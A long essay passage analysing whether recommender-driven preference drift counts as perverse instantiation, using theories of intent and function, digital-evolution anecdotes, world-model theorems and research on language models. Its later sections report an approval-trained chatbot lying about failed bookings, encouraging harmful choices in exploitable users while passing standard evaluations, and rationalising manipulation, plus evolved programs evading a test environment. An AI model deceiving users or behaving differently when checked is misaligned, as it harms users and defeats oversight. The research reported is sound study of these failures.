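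The same thing can happen in the two-item feed. Suppose a user has always clicked on B 65 per cent of the time, but the ranker's estimate for B is 0.40, so it shows A, estimated at 0.50. A promotion then puts B on the screen twice, and the user clicks both times. If each click moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 1, B's estimate rises to 0.46 and then to 0.51, and the ranker switches to B. In the earlier version of this example, three chance showings gave the user a taste for B. Here the user's taste has not changed, but the company's records would look much the same in both cases.

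Luo and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that the recommender changed more than its users did. Recommendations shifted towards the kinds of video that fans of celebrity content had tended to see before the campaign. Use of live streams, which lie outside the short-video recommender, did not change. People also became more likely to play recommended videos, but the increase occurred across nearly all categories and was not significantly larger for those related to celebrities. If the campaign had given people a new taste for celebrities, the increase should have been largest there.

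This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. A recommender also changes its recommendations when tastes change, so the shift in the feed fits either explanation. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games in the feed rose by 3.9 per cent relative to the control group, while the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6 per cent. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the campaign would matter most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out another explanation, that the videos made people feel more attached to the platform.

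Experiments with automated accounts show more plainly that a feed can change without any change in the user's preferences. Liu and colleagues mention one in which the videos became slightly more extreme as the accounts followed YouTube's recommendations. This cannot be preference drift, because automated accounts have no preferences. In another experiment, accounts with an extremist viewing history switched to moderate videos, and the recommendations soon stopped reflecting the old history.

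For these reasons, higher engagement after months on a feed is not enough to show that users have become easier to satisfy. The best evidence that a change in people can raise a score comes from Google's advertising experiments, which gave both groups the same treatment after each test. However, that change may not have been preference drift.

### Whether the change explains the policy

Most of the disagreement in the forum thread was about why an algorithm shows extreme content. The commenter reallyeli saw no reason to prefer Russell's explanation to the simpler one that people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. This makes them more radical, they click on more of it, and the cycle continues. Freitas-Groff also preferred this explanation. Another commenter, nora, defended Russell's argument, provided that people's preferences can change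 in the way he describes and that recommenders are strong enough to detect it. She thought both were probably true.

Both explanations predict extreme feeds and radicalised users, so more evidence of radicalisation could not distinguish them. We could distinguish them by finding out, as reallyeli asks, whether training would select the same model if extreme content did not make people more predictable. This applies the frozen-taste test to the training process instead of to a single ranker.

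A company can't freeze the tastes of real users, but it could approximate the test with a method that Google used for advertisements. It would compare policies on a new random sample of users each day, so that no policy could benefit from changes it had caused earlier. It would also run an ordinary test that keeps each user on the same policy for months. In the two-item example, A would win the first test, and B would win the second if it ran long enough. If the same policy won both, the company could explain its choice without drift. If different policies won, this might still be because the longer test gave the ranker more time to learn about each user, so the company would have to give both rankers equally good records of their users.

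The same commenter suggested a second experiment, which would test an algorithm directly by having it choose between an item that people are very likely to click on and one that fewer would click on but that polarises those who do. An algorithm that follows immediate clicks would choose the first. If the tested algorithm kept choosing the second, and polarised users did click more later, the simpler explanation would fail. The commenter was unsure whether real content of the second kind exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated learner behaved this way when it showed right-wing items to left-wing users, but their simulation included such items by design.

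The X experiments give the simpler explanation some support. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm favours posts that get many likes, reposts and comments. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts get more engagement than other posts, but that the hostile posts got no more than other political posts. Immediate engagement may therefore explain why a feed contains a lot of politics, but it would not by itself explain why the algorithm would favour the most hostile political posts.

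None of these experiments changed how a platform trains or selects its rankers, so none tests whether drift is the reason for a policy. Until one does, the simpler explanation is better for ordinary feeds, because it requires only that rankers favour what people are likely to click on now. The clearest exceptions are Google's decision to show fewer advertisements and Meta's test of fewer notifications, and both are very different from the radicalisation Russell describes.

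## Whether unplanned drift meets the definition

When a company's test keeps "show B", it has produced a method for raising clicks, although no part of the test predicts how the method works. It is unclear whether this counts as discovering a method in Bostrom's sense.

Theories of intention, agency and biological function address nearly the same problem, which is to explain when an effect is the reason for a behaviour and when it is only a result. They differ mostly on whether anyone or anything has to foresee the effect for it to be the reason.

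### Accounts that require a reasoner

In a thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main track before it reaches the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. The lever and the death are the same in both versions, but if the side track were empty, pulling the lever would save the five only in the first. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, note that people typically judge pulling the lever to be less permissible in the loop.

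Their rough test is that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. To work out what the agent would have done, they need the probabilities it gives to different accounts of how the world works and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. A one-step ranker estimates how likely a click is, but it has no belief about how a clip will affect the user's tastes, so it cannot intend to change them.

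*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as having intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The paper distinguishes this from having an incentive, which a system may never act on because it has too little data, training or capacity. A system may also do what an incentive rewards by accident, for instance while trying options at random. The paper acknowledges that there is no consensus on what it takes to "understand" a system as planning.

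Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) starts from the treatment of intent in criminal law. As Carroll and colleagues summarise his most basic definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The foresight condition rules out the one-step ranker. It is also subjective, so a change in users doesn't count as intended unless the system itself predicted it, even if any outside expert could have. Ashton suggests that foresight may be easier to establish for an algorithm than for a person, since someone with access to the algorithm can presumably observe what it foresees. That seems right for a table of values, but in large neural networks any world model is usually implicit and hard to read.

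English law treats the means to an end as directly intended, so drift that a planner causes in order to get clicks would count as intended, even if clicks were its only goal. The law also recognises indirect intent, which covers side effects that the agent foresees as almost certain. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. Indirect intent doesn't apply to a ranker that foresees nothing, but it might apply to a company whose researchers have warned that a ranking policy is changing its users.

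*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea of a means into a more exact test of intention. In the first version of its definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the insurance money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were certain to burn anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

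Beliefs matter here too. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to kill his uncle when he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused something he wanted, but he did not intend to cause it this way. Similarly, a one-step ranker can cause drift that may bring it more clicks, but nothing in the ranker represents the link between the two.

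Ward and colleagues also apply their definition to a recommender. A user likes either comedy or drama, and the recommender can tell which from past behaviour. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches the preference, so always matching the preference and always showing addictive content both earn the maximum reward. A recommender that shows addictive content intends the user to watch, because if the user were certain to watch anyway, any other content would do just as well. If the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching, the recommender gets its reward but doesn't intend this outcome, because it cannot affect whether the user falls asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition gives the opposite answers, because it counts only the best possible outcomes as intended.

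The user's liking for comedy or drama never changes in that example, so the recommender intends the watching and not any drift. We can test for drift by going back to items A and B and a planner that shows B from the start. Suppose the user's tastes would develop as they do when the feed shows only B, whatever it actually showed. B's click chance would rise from 0.40 to 0.90, and A's would stay at 0.50. The planner would show A twice, while A was still ahead, and B from then on, for an expected gain of 0.15 clicks over showing B throughout. It would have no reason to show B early if the change in taste were guaranteed, so its original reason must have been to cause that change, and by this test it intends the drift.

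The test also helps classify the one-step ranker that stays with B after three chance showings. This case was hard to classify because the ranker would return to A if the user's tastes were frozen at their starting values. But the ranker would still show B if the user's taste for B were certain to keep rising whatever the feed showed. Its choice therefore depends on the user's tastes having changed, but it never shows B in order to change them.

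### Accounts based on adaptation and history

We often cannot inspect a system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their test. An observer makes the outcome certain and checks whether the system changes its policy, which would indicate that it had intended the outcome. The two versions agree if the system always finds the best policy after any change and switches only when the new policy is strictly better. Without those assumptions, the behavioural version can mislead. For example, GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the extra sentence may have changed what the model took the text to be, or how it weighed being helpful against being harmless.

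*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as anything that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

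Kenton and colleagues apply this to a proposal by Everitt and colleagues, which tries to remove a recommender's incentive to change a user's opinions. The recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks, calculated from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that the result depends on where the predictions come from. If engineers derive them from records of past clicks, as is common, those records already reflect how content changes people. If people began to react differently, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. They conclude that, on this interpretation, the system is still influencing people in a goal-directed way.

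One-step rankers also learn from past clicks, but whether they pass the same test depends on what we count as the policy. Suppose that each showing of A bored the user and lowered A's click chance by 0.05. After two showings A would have lost its lead over B, and the ranker would soon switch, so its choices depend on how items affect tastes. But a ranker that is always given the exact current click chances follows one rule throughout, which is to show whichever item has the higher chance now. Boredom changes only the numbers that go into the rule, so the ranker has not adapted if we treat the rule as the policy. A bandit does adapt if we model its whole run and treat its changing estimates as part of the policy.

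Kenton and colleagues accept that their classification depends on which variables the modeller includes. Their method uses extra "mechanism" variables, which describe how each ordinary variable depends on its causes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the same causal model can be written with or without these variables, and that the method finds an agent in one version but not in the other.

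Philosophers of biology face a related problem when they ask what an organ is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and although nobody planned either effect, only pumping seems to be what the heart is for. Larry Wright's "Functions" (1973) argues that a thing is for an effect if it has that effect and is there because it does. Hearts exist because they pump blood, not because they make noise. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) ties function more closely to a history of copying, in which earlier items of the same kind had the effect and this helps explain why later ones exist. Drift that is a means to a higher score fits Wright's account, because its effect on the score explains why the recommender behaves in the way that causes it.

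Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's formula with the case of a broken hose that leaks gas and knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak continues because it knocks him out, but knocking him out is hardly the leak's function. The ranker that stays with B after three chance showings is similar. B remains on the screen because showing it changed the user, so the drift has a function under Wright's formula. It has none under Millikan's version, since nothing copied "show B" from earlier cases in which it had changed people.

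### The four cases compared

The table lists questions based on these accounts, with answers for four cases. The selected policy is "show B", which a company has kept after a twenty-showing test. The long-run reward learner is a simple learner with a table of values. "Only with testing" and "only with training" mean yes for the policy together with the process that produced it, but no for the finished policy alone.

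| Question | One-step ranker | Selected policy | Long-run reward learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can we understand it as planning the drift? | No | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Does it foresee the drift? | No | No | No | Yes |
| By its own beliefs, would another action be as good if the drift were certain anyway? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Would its policy in fact change if the drift were certain anyway? | No | Only with testing | Only with training | Yes |
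| Would its policy adapt if items affected tastes differently? | Depends on what counts as its policy | Only with testing | Only with training | Yes |
| Is the behaviour there because of the drift? | Only after a chance change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did some process copy or strengthen the behaviour because of the drift? | No | Yes | Yes | Indirectly |

The long-run learner gives up clicks now for more clicks later, as a planner would, so an observer might fairly describe it as planning. But its table holds no prediction of what the user will like. Although a planner's new plan has no history of copying, on Millikan's account the plan gets its function from the planning mechanism that produced it, which does have one.

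For a selected policy, the behavioural test also depends on which alternatives the company tries. If it tries only "always A" and "always B", B still wins when the drift is guaranteed, with 15.25 clicks over twenty showings to A's 10.00. If the company also tries "A twice, then B", guaranteeing the drift changes which policy wins. With ordinary users, the new policy collects 0.50 and 0.51 of a click from A's two showings and 13.45 clicks from B's eighteen, for a total of 14.46, and loses to "always B". With the drift guaranteed, it collects 15.40 and wins.

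### Where the agent is

Several answers in the table change if the testing or training counts as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues use a thermostat to illustrate this. If the heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would go on switching it as before, so they don't consider the thermostat alone an agent. They consider the thermostat and the process that created it an agent together, because designers who had known about the change would have built the thermostat differently. Similarly, they count a reinforcement learning process together with the policy it trains as an agent, but usually not the trained policy alone, because nothing adjusts it any more. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

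A fixed policy of showing B would therefore not be an agent, but the policy and the A/B test together would be, because the test would keep A if users' tastes could not change. We could say that the recommender has no aims concerning its users, and also that something that adapts towards a goal picked the policy that changes them.

In population-based training, this larger system has a clear boundary: it contains the learners, the scores and the rule for copying, but no people. The boundary is less clear in a company, because staff write the variants, choose the measure and the length of the test, and decide what to keep. Counting staff as part of the system would place the people whose intentions matter in Bostrom's definition inside the system that violates those intentions, but leaving them out would also exclude much of the search for a method. Automated testing of the kind YouTube has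 tried makes the boundary clearer, because software proposes the candidates and chooses which to test.

Including the process also affects how quickly the system can respond. Suppose one feed shows B because of last year's test and another because a planner predicts that B will grow on people. Both feeds look the same as long as users respond as they did last year. Then new users arrive whose tastes never change. The policy selected by the test keeps showing B and gets 8.00 clicks per user over twenty showings, when A would have gotten 10.00. The next test would correct this, but only after some users had gone through it. A planner that learned of the change could switch before showing B to any of the new users. If its world model were out of date, it would make the same mistake.

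Ward and colleagues describe a case like this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. One learner trained only on levels with the coin at the far right end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it ran on to the end of the level. Another learner trained with coins in many places and collected them wherever they were. On ordinary levels both learners finish at the coin, so researchers have to move the coin to see that the first learner was never pursuing it. Similarly, you can't tell from a feed's ordinary behaviour whether it is the work of a planner or the product of a test.

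### Three readings of "discovering"

Read strictly, Bostrom's definition requires the system to find its method by reasoning, predicting that the method will satisfy the goal's criterion before relying on it. The smile example supports this reading. The machine goes straight from amusing people to paralysing all of them, and a process that can keep only what has already worked could not make that jump, because paralysis would have no record of success. The machine must also predict what the programmers would do in order to hide its aims until they can no longer stop it. The strict reading therefore reserves the term for the failure that Bostrom most wanted to warn about, which testing would not reveal.

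On this reading, whether drift counts as perverse instantiation depends on facts inside the system that may be impossible to check. Kasirzadeh and Evans's learner reliably polarised simulated users with only six counts and a table of values. Their learner would not count as perverse instantiation, but a planner that showed the same items to the same users for the same reward would. If a large neural network replaced the table, it might be impossible to tell whether the system was planning.

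Under a second reading, blind search can meet the definition, provided that the search kept the method because the method satisfied the criterion. The best support for this selection reading comes from digital evolution, in which software copies programs with random changes, scores them with a *fitness function* and breeds from those with high scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about this kind of work, many about programs that scored well in ways nobody wanted.

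Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would develop limbs or snake-like movements. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid, and picked up speed by falling over. To prevent this, he had to let them settle before scoring began.

Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jumped. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far from the ground the block that had started lowest could get. Creatures evolved with a heavy "head" on a long thin pole. They fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, and some scored nearly ten times as well as before without jumping. This resembles the sequence in Bostrom's chapter, where each patch to the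 goal leads to another unwanted method, but here no machine was thinking about the patches.

Even behaviour that looks like deception can arise without foresight. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received the test environment's inputs, which were always the same. Ofria then varied the inputs to match those of the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication, so some passed the test and replicated quickly afterwards.

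Lehman and colleagues state that evolution lacks foresight and intention, yet they repeatedly describe it as discovering solutions. Like Katja Grace in her account of Bostrom's chapter, they compare the results to stories about genies. Their anecdotes show that a process without foresight can find ways to satisfy a criterion while defeating its purpose, and that researchers naturally call this discovery. Lehman and colleagues selected the anecdotes from 90 that researchers submitted, so the anecdotes cannot show how often such results occur.

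The selection reading has drawbacks too. It covers trivial failures, such as an evolved repair that made a faulty sorting program always return an empty list, because the test did not count an empty list as out of order. It attributes the discovery to the process around the machine rather than to the machine. It also requires evidence of whether the process would have kept the same policy if the method had not raised the score. Researchers can get that evidence for simulated creatures by rerunning the experiment, but for a company's feed they would need tests like the ones Freitas-Groff's commenters proposed.

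On the outcome reading, a case counts as perverse instantiation if the criterion is satisfied and the result violates the intentions behind it, whether or not anything discovered a way to do this. This reading is practical because an outsider can check both conditions without access to the system or its training. It also suits people who have been harmed, who may not care how a feed came to harm them. And it fits Bostrom's general advice to include everything we care about in whatever quantity a powerful process maximises.

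But on the outcome reading, any harmful side effect of a poor measure counts as perverse instantiation. A fault at Microsoft made users keep reloading a blank page. If page views were the criterion, the fault satisfied it and served nobody's purpose, but no process had found the fault or kept it because it raised page views. Similarly, in one of the evolution anecdotes, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched target files. One program deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring software then gave full marks to that program and all the others. Because every program gained equally, selection could not favor the one that had deleted the files. Sims's falling creatures, by contrast, outscored their rivals by falling and bred because of it.

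Unlike the outcome reading, the selection reading separates these cases. Its verdict also doesn't depend on whether someone can find a world model inside a network. For both reasons it seems the best of the three for classifying recommender systems, though it gives up the strict reading's emphasis on foresight. It excludes the ordinary drift that a one-step ranker causes, but includes drift under a selected policy or a long-run reward learner where the gain from changing users explains the choice. Those cases meet the discovery condition, but they must also meet the definition's other conditions to count as perverse instantiation.

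### Whether the operator's intentions are violated

A company might reply that it wanted engagement and got it, so the drift went against nobody's intentions. Bostrom's definition refers to the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal, so users' wishes count only if the programmers cared about them. If a company wants clicks by any means, drift that raises clicks gives the company what it wanted. The company may still be wronging its users, but the drift isn't a perverse instantiation.

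Few companies describe clicks as their only aim, and some of their conduct suggests that they use clicks as a proxy for something else. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender companies have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait in their feeds. A company that cared only about immediate clicks would have left those posts where they were. The demotions show that the score was incomplete, but they don't show that the companies cared about users' tastes, since the companies may have acted to protect their reputation or later revenue.

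Better evidence would be what staff do when they learn how the score went up. If they undo the change, the method had probably violated their intentions. Google's reduction in advertisements and Meta's test of fewer notifications are the clearest cases in which a slow change in users favoured a policy. Staff wanted the result in both cases, so neither meets the violation condition on any of the three readings.

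Whether drift meets the definition can also change over time. Suppose an automated loop has been favouring a policy because it makes users angrier, and nobody at the company knows. If the staff would have objected, the drift violates their intentions until they find out. If they then let it continue, it no longer does. From that point the staff are using software to change their users, which Carroll and colleagues treat separately from manipulation that no human intended.

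### Whether drift has to be malignant

Bostrom classes perverse instantiation as a malignant failure mode, meaning that it involves an existential catastrophe, either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The harm done by recommenders falls far short of that. Even the worst consequences in Russell's account, such as the end of NATO, would leave people able to switch off the feed and try something else. If malignance is part of the definition, preference drift does not qualify, however it comes about, and neither does the case of the creatures that fell over instead of walking.

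The definition of perverse instantiation arguably doesn't depend on the size of the disaster, which comes from the surrounding chapter. The term is defined as a method that satisfies a goal's criterion but violates the intention behind it. A machine could satisfy "make us smile" perversely in a laboratory with one volunteer, and the mistake in the goal would be the same. Writers who call recommender drift perverse instantiation are using the term in this sense only. They should not also conclude that such a failure allows no second try, because a company that notices harmful drift can change its ranker, even if its users' tastes take years to recover.

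### Manipulation without intent

The same disagreement arises over whether software can manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems both with requiring intent and with leaving it out. Requiring it means investigators must measure intent, and there is no agreed way to do that. Without the requirement, a system counts as a manipulator even if it does something covert, harmful and profitable only once, while trying options at random. The strict and outcome readings have similar problems.

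The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of an intention to do so, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A ranker can't meet this standard because it can't be careful or reckless, but a company may well meet it if it lets an automated loop search for higher engagement and never checks what the winning policies do to people.

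Laws differ on whether manipulation and deception require intent. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American law on deceptive trading does not require intent, but courts still treat proof of it as important evidence. Lawmakers have practical reasons to look at effects, since they want to prevent harm and intent is hard to prove, especially for an algorithm.

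The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. It prohibits certain AI techniques "with the objective to or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour, where this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The final Act of 2024 keeps this alternative with the wording "with the objective, or the effect of", so the prohibition can apply even if nobody intended the distortion.

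However, the techniques must be subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive, so purpose still matters. Franklin and colleagues interpret "purposefully manipulative" in terms of incentives, intent and covertness. For intent they use Ashton's conditions, which include predicting that the action will lead to the outcome. Under that interpretation, neither a one-step ranker nor a selected policy would qualify on its own, however much it distorted behaviour. They also favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques, which would cover influence that affects a person's values and beliefs in ways the person is unlikely to notice. Slow drift could fit that description, but the definition still refers to techniques that "aim at" influencing behaviour.

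Drift raises a further difficulty because the prohibition covers distorted behaviour and harmful decisions, and drift is a change in what people want. Franklin and colleagues recommend adding preferences to the text, arguing that a system could otherwise fall outside the rule if it altered someone's preferences now and the harmful behaviour followed much later. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that the Act does cover significant harms that accumulate over time, but doubts that it will prevent those that build up through long conversations with chatbots. He also cites a British coroner's finding that recommended content about self-harm directly contributed to a teenager's death. Such a finding does not require anyone to establish why the software selected the content or whether the teenager's preferences had changed.

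## What the ranker case implies for systems that can plan

Russell describes recommenders mainly as a warning about more capable machines, which he expects to reshape people far more thoroughly if their goals are equally poor. Kanwal and Tran (2026) similarly write in *Constructive Alignment* that as AI systems become more capable, personalised and persistent, their role in shaping what people want "becomes unavoidable".

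Kanwal and Tran draw on psychological research into how preferences form. For instance, people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preference was weak or uncertain beforehand. Such findings suggest that a system that influences people's choices can also influence their tastes. But Kanwal and Tran don't test whether a more capable system would influence tastes more.

### The inference from weak systems to strong ones

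Russell's inference works well if the weak system changes people because doing so raises its score. A stronger system scored the same way should then find better ways to change them. The simulated learner that polarised its users is a case of this kind. It had only six counts to work from, so a better-informed learner would probably do more.

The inference is much weaker when drift is a by-product. In the feed with items A and B, a one-step ranker that predicted every current click probability exactly would still show A throughout, because the gain from changing the user comes later. To turn it into a system that seeks to change the user, someone would have to train it over a longer horizon, select among versions by their long-run results, or enable it to plan. Companies have commercial reasons to do all three, so Russell's conclusion may be right even where this step of his argument fails.

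A sceptic can draw the opposite lesson from the same cases, that rankers tell us little about systems that can plan. Rankers show that a score can rise without giving designers what they wanted, but people already knew that from exam results and sales targets. The machine that paralyses faces also searches options far from anything it has tried, hides its aims, and can reach everyone's facial muscles. A ranker does none of this. It picks from a catalogue of items that other people made, and paralysing people is not among its options.

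The table separates the parts of the smile example that rankers provide evidence for from those they don't.

| Part of the smile example | Evidence from rankers | What a case about planners still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The score leaves out something the designers care about | Plentiful | Little more |
| Changing people can raise the score | Simulations, and some experiments with advertisements | Evidence about the planner's own task |
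| A process keeps a method because it raises the score | Selection and long-run reward, mostly in simulations | Evidence about how developers train and select the planner |
| The system predicts what an untried method would do | None | A world model, and signs that the system uses it |
| The system hides its aims | None | Behaviour that depends on whether anyone is watching |
| The system can carry the method out | Only by choosing what to show | Details of its access to the world |

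The sceptic is right that rankers provide almost no evidence about the conditions in the last three rows. But this doesn't suggest that planners would fail to meet those conditions, because a ranker is the wrong system to test them on.

### When competence requires a world model

A planner needs information about how its actions change people before it can choose an action for the change it will cause in someone. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent cannot have certain kinds of competence without information about how its actions change its surroundings.

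They consider an agent that can receive many different goals. A goal may have several steps, such as reaching one situation and then another, and may let the agent choose between two or more sequences of steps. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, where δ (delta) is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent.

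Let *p* be the true probability that a certain action, taken in a certain situation, has a certain result. The theorem says that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate of *p* with an error of at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *p* is 0.5, the failure rate δ is 0.1 and the goal depth *n* is 51, the estimate is off by at most about 0.11. At a depth of 501, the maximum error falls to about 0.03, and even with a failure rate of 0.9 it is only 0.10. So an agent that has even modest success on very long goals must encode fairly accurate information.

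The estimate comes from making the agent choose between two bets. Suppose that showing a calm user an angry clip makes the user angry three times in ten, and that the user can calm down between tries. The agent's goal is for the clip to work either at most *k* times in ten tries or more than *k* times, and its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. If *k* is 2, "more than two" is the better bet, at 62 per cent. If *k* is 3, "at most three" is better, at 65 per cent. A good agent therefore switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* rises from 2 to 3, which places the probability near 0.3. The agent never reports a probability, but its behaviour must reflect one for it to bet well.

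Richens and colleagues prove a contrasting result for agents whose goals depend only on what happens immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal at every task of this kind, its choices can show that one action is likelier to work than another, but each of the probabilities could still lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One-step systems may still contain world models, but success at one-step tasks is no evidence that they do.

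The main theorem makes strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of situations, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and actions always have the same effects. The agent sees its situation fully and never acts at random. It must also stay within the failure rate on every goal it might receive, although the proof uses only a small set of them. Richens and colleagues tested agents that violated this last assumption in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

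*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that cannot fully observe their situation, provided their failure rate is below one half. However, the goals still refer to the true situation rather than to what the agent observes, so an agent can reach a goal without any sign that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer only to observations. In the extreme case where all situations look the same to the agent, the best behaviour doesn't depend on the true probabilities.

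That exception matters for recommenders, because a platform observes clicks and its score counts clicks, while tastes stay hidden. A more basic reason the theorem doesn't cover recommenders is that they usually have only one goal. The proof compares what an agent does under different goals, so it doesn't apply to a system that only ever pursues clicks. The Q-learner that shows B from the start would do the same if B's click chance rose by 0.06 with each showing instead of 0.05, so its choices don't reveal how fast the taste grows. The theorem also requires tastes to return to where they began, which a user's tastes need not do, and in the A and B example they only rise.

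A general assistant that follows instructions from many people is much closer to the agents in the theorem. If it were reliably good at long and varied tasks that depend on how people respond, such as teaching or negotiating, it would probably have to encode a lot about how its actions change people. But it might only be good at other tasks. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that a common kind of suboptimal agent cannot keep to any fixed failure rate on goals of unlimited depth. The paper therefore links competence at goals that depend on a particular effect to accuracy about that effect alone. An agent could have accurate information about how a website responds to a login and almost none about how tastes develop.

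Lu and colleagues also obtain a tighter limit on the error. With *p* at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and a depth of 50, the limit is about 0.04, compared with about 0.11 from the earlier theorem. But their procedure for certifying an agent needs the true probability as an input, and nobody knows the true probability that a given video will change a given person's tastes.

Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. "World model" is also a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy that only produces actions can be seen as implicitly containing one. The theorems therefore show that some capable agents have the information needed for "discovering" in the strict sense, which requires foresight, but they don't show what the agents do with it.

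### Language models trained on approval

Language models can produce any text, so they have far more options than a ranker. Researchers have also trained them on scores that resemble clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is small by present standards and had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and training made well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

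Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings if the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel. In another, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage users who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, because they rated it well when it agreed.

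Real users of a therapy chatbot would often reward honest advice, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated users easy to exploit. Even when these were 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while advising everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

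The result is relevant to the sceptic's point about concealment. A safety team checking average behaviour would have missed the harm, even though the chatbot was not hiding it, because training had fitted the chatbot's responses to each kind of user. A one-step ranker fits its choices to users in the same way, so machines that deliberately hide their aims may be only part of the problem.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, ruling out one method left another available, as in Bostrom's chapter. With this filtering, the chatbot stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded but started talking users out of booking, which the judging model was worse at spotting.

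These experiments provide little evidence of planning, however. Each therapy conversation consisted of a single response, so the chatbot could not benefit later from changing a user. It learned which users would reward which responses, and their tastes did not change. In the setting closest to preference drift, users asked whether to do something risky, such as try smoking. The chatbot's first message affected whether they did it, and those who did tended to enjoy it and give higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Here the effect on the user was a means to a higher score, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the users to respond this way and that the setup is unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two.

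Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. The chatbot nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and often expressed a willingness to manipulate people for their own good. This may not be evidence of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer, and the chatbot had not written any reasoning during training. The researchers suggest that training distorted the reasoning to fit behaviour it had already rewarded.

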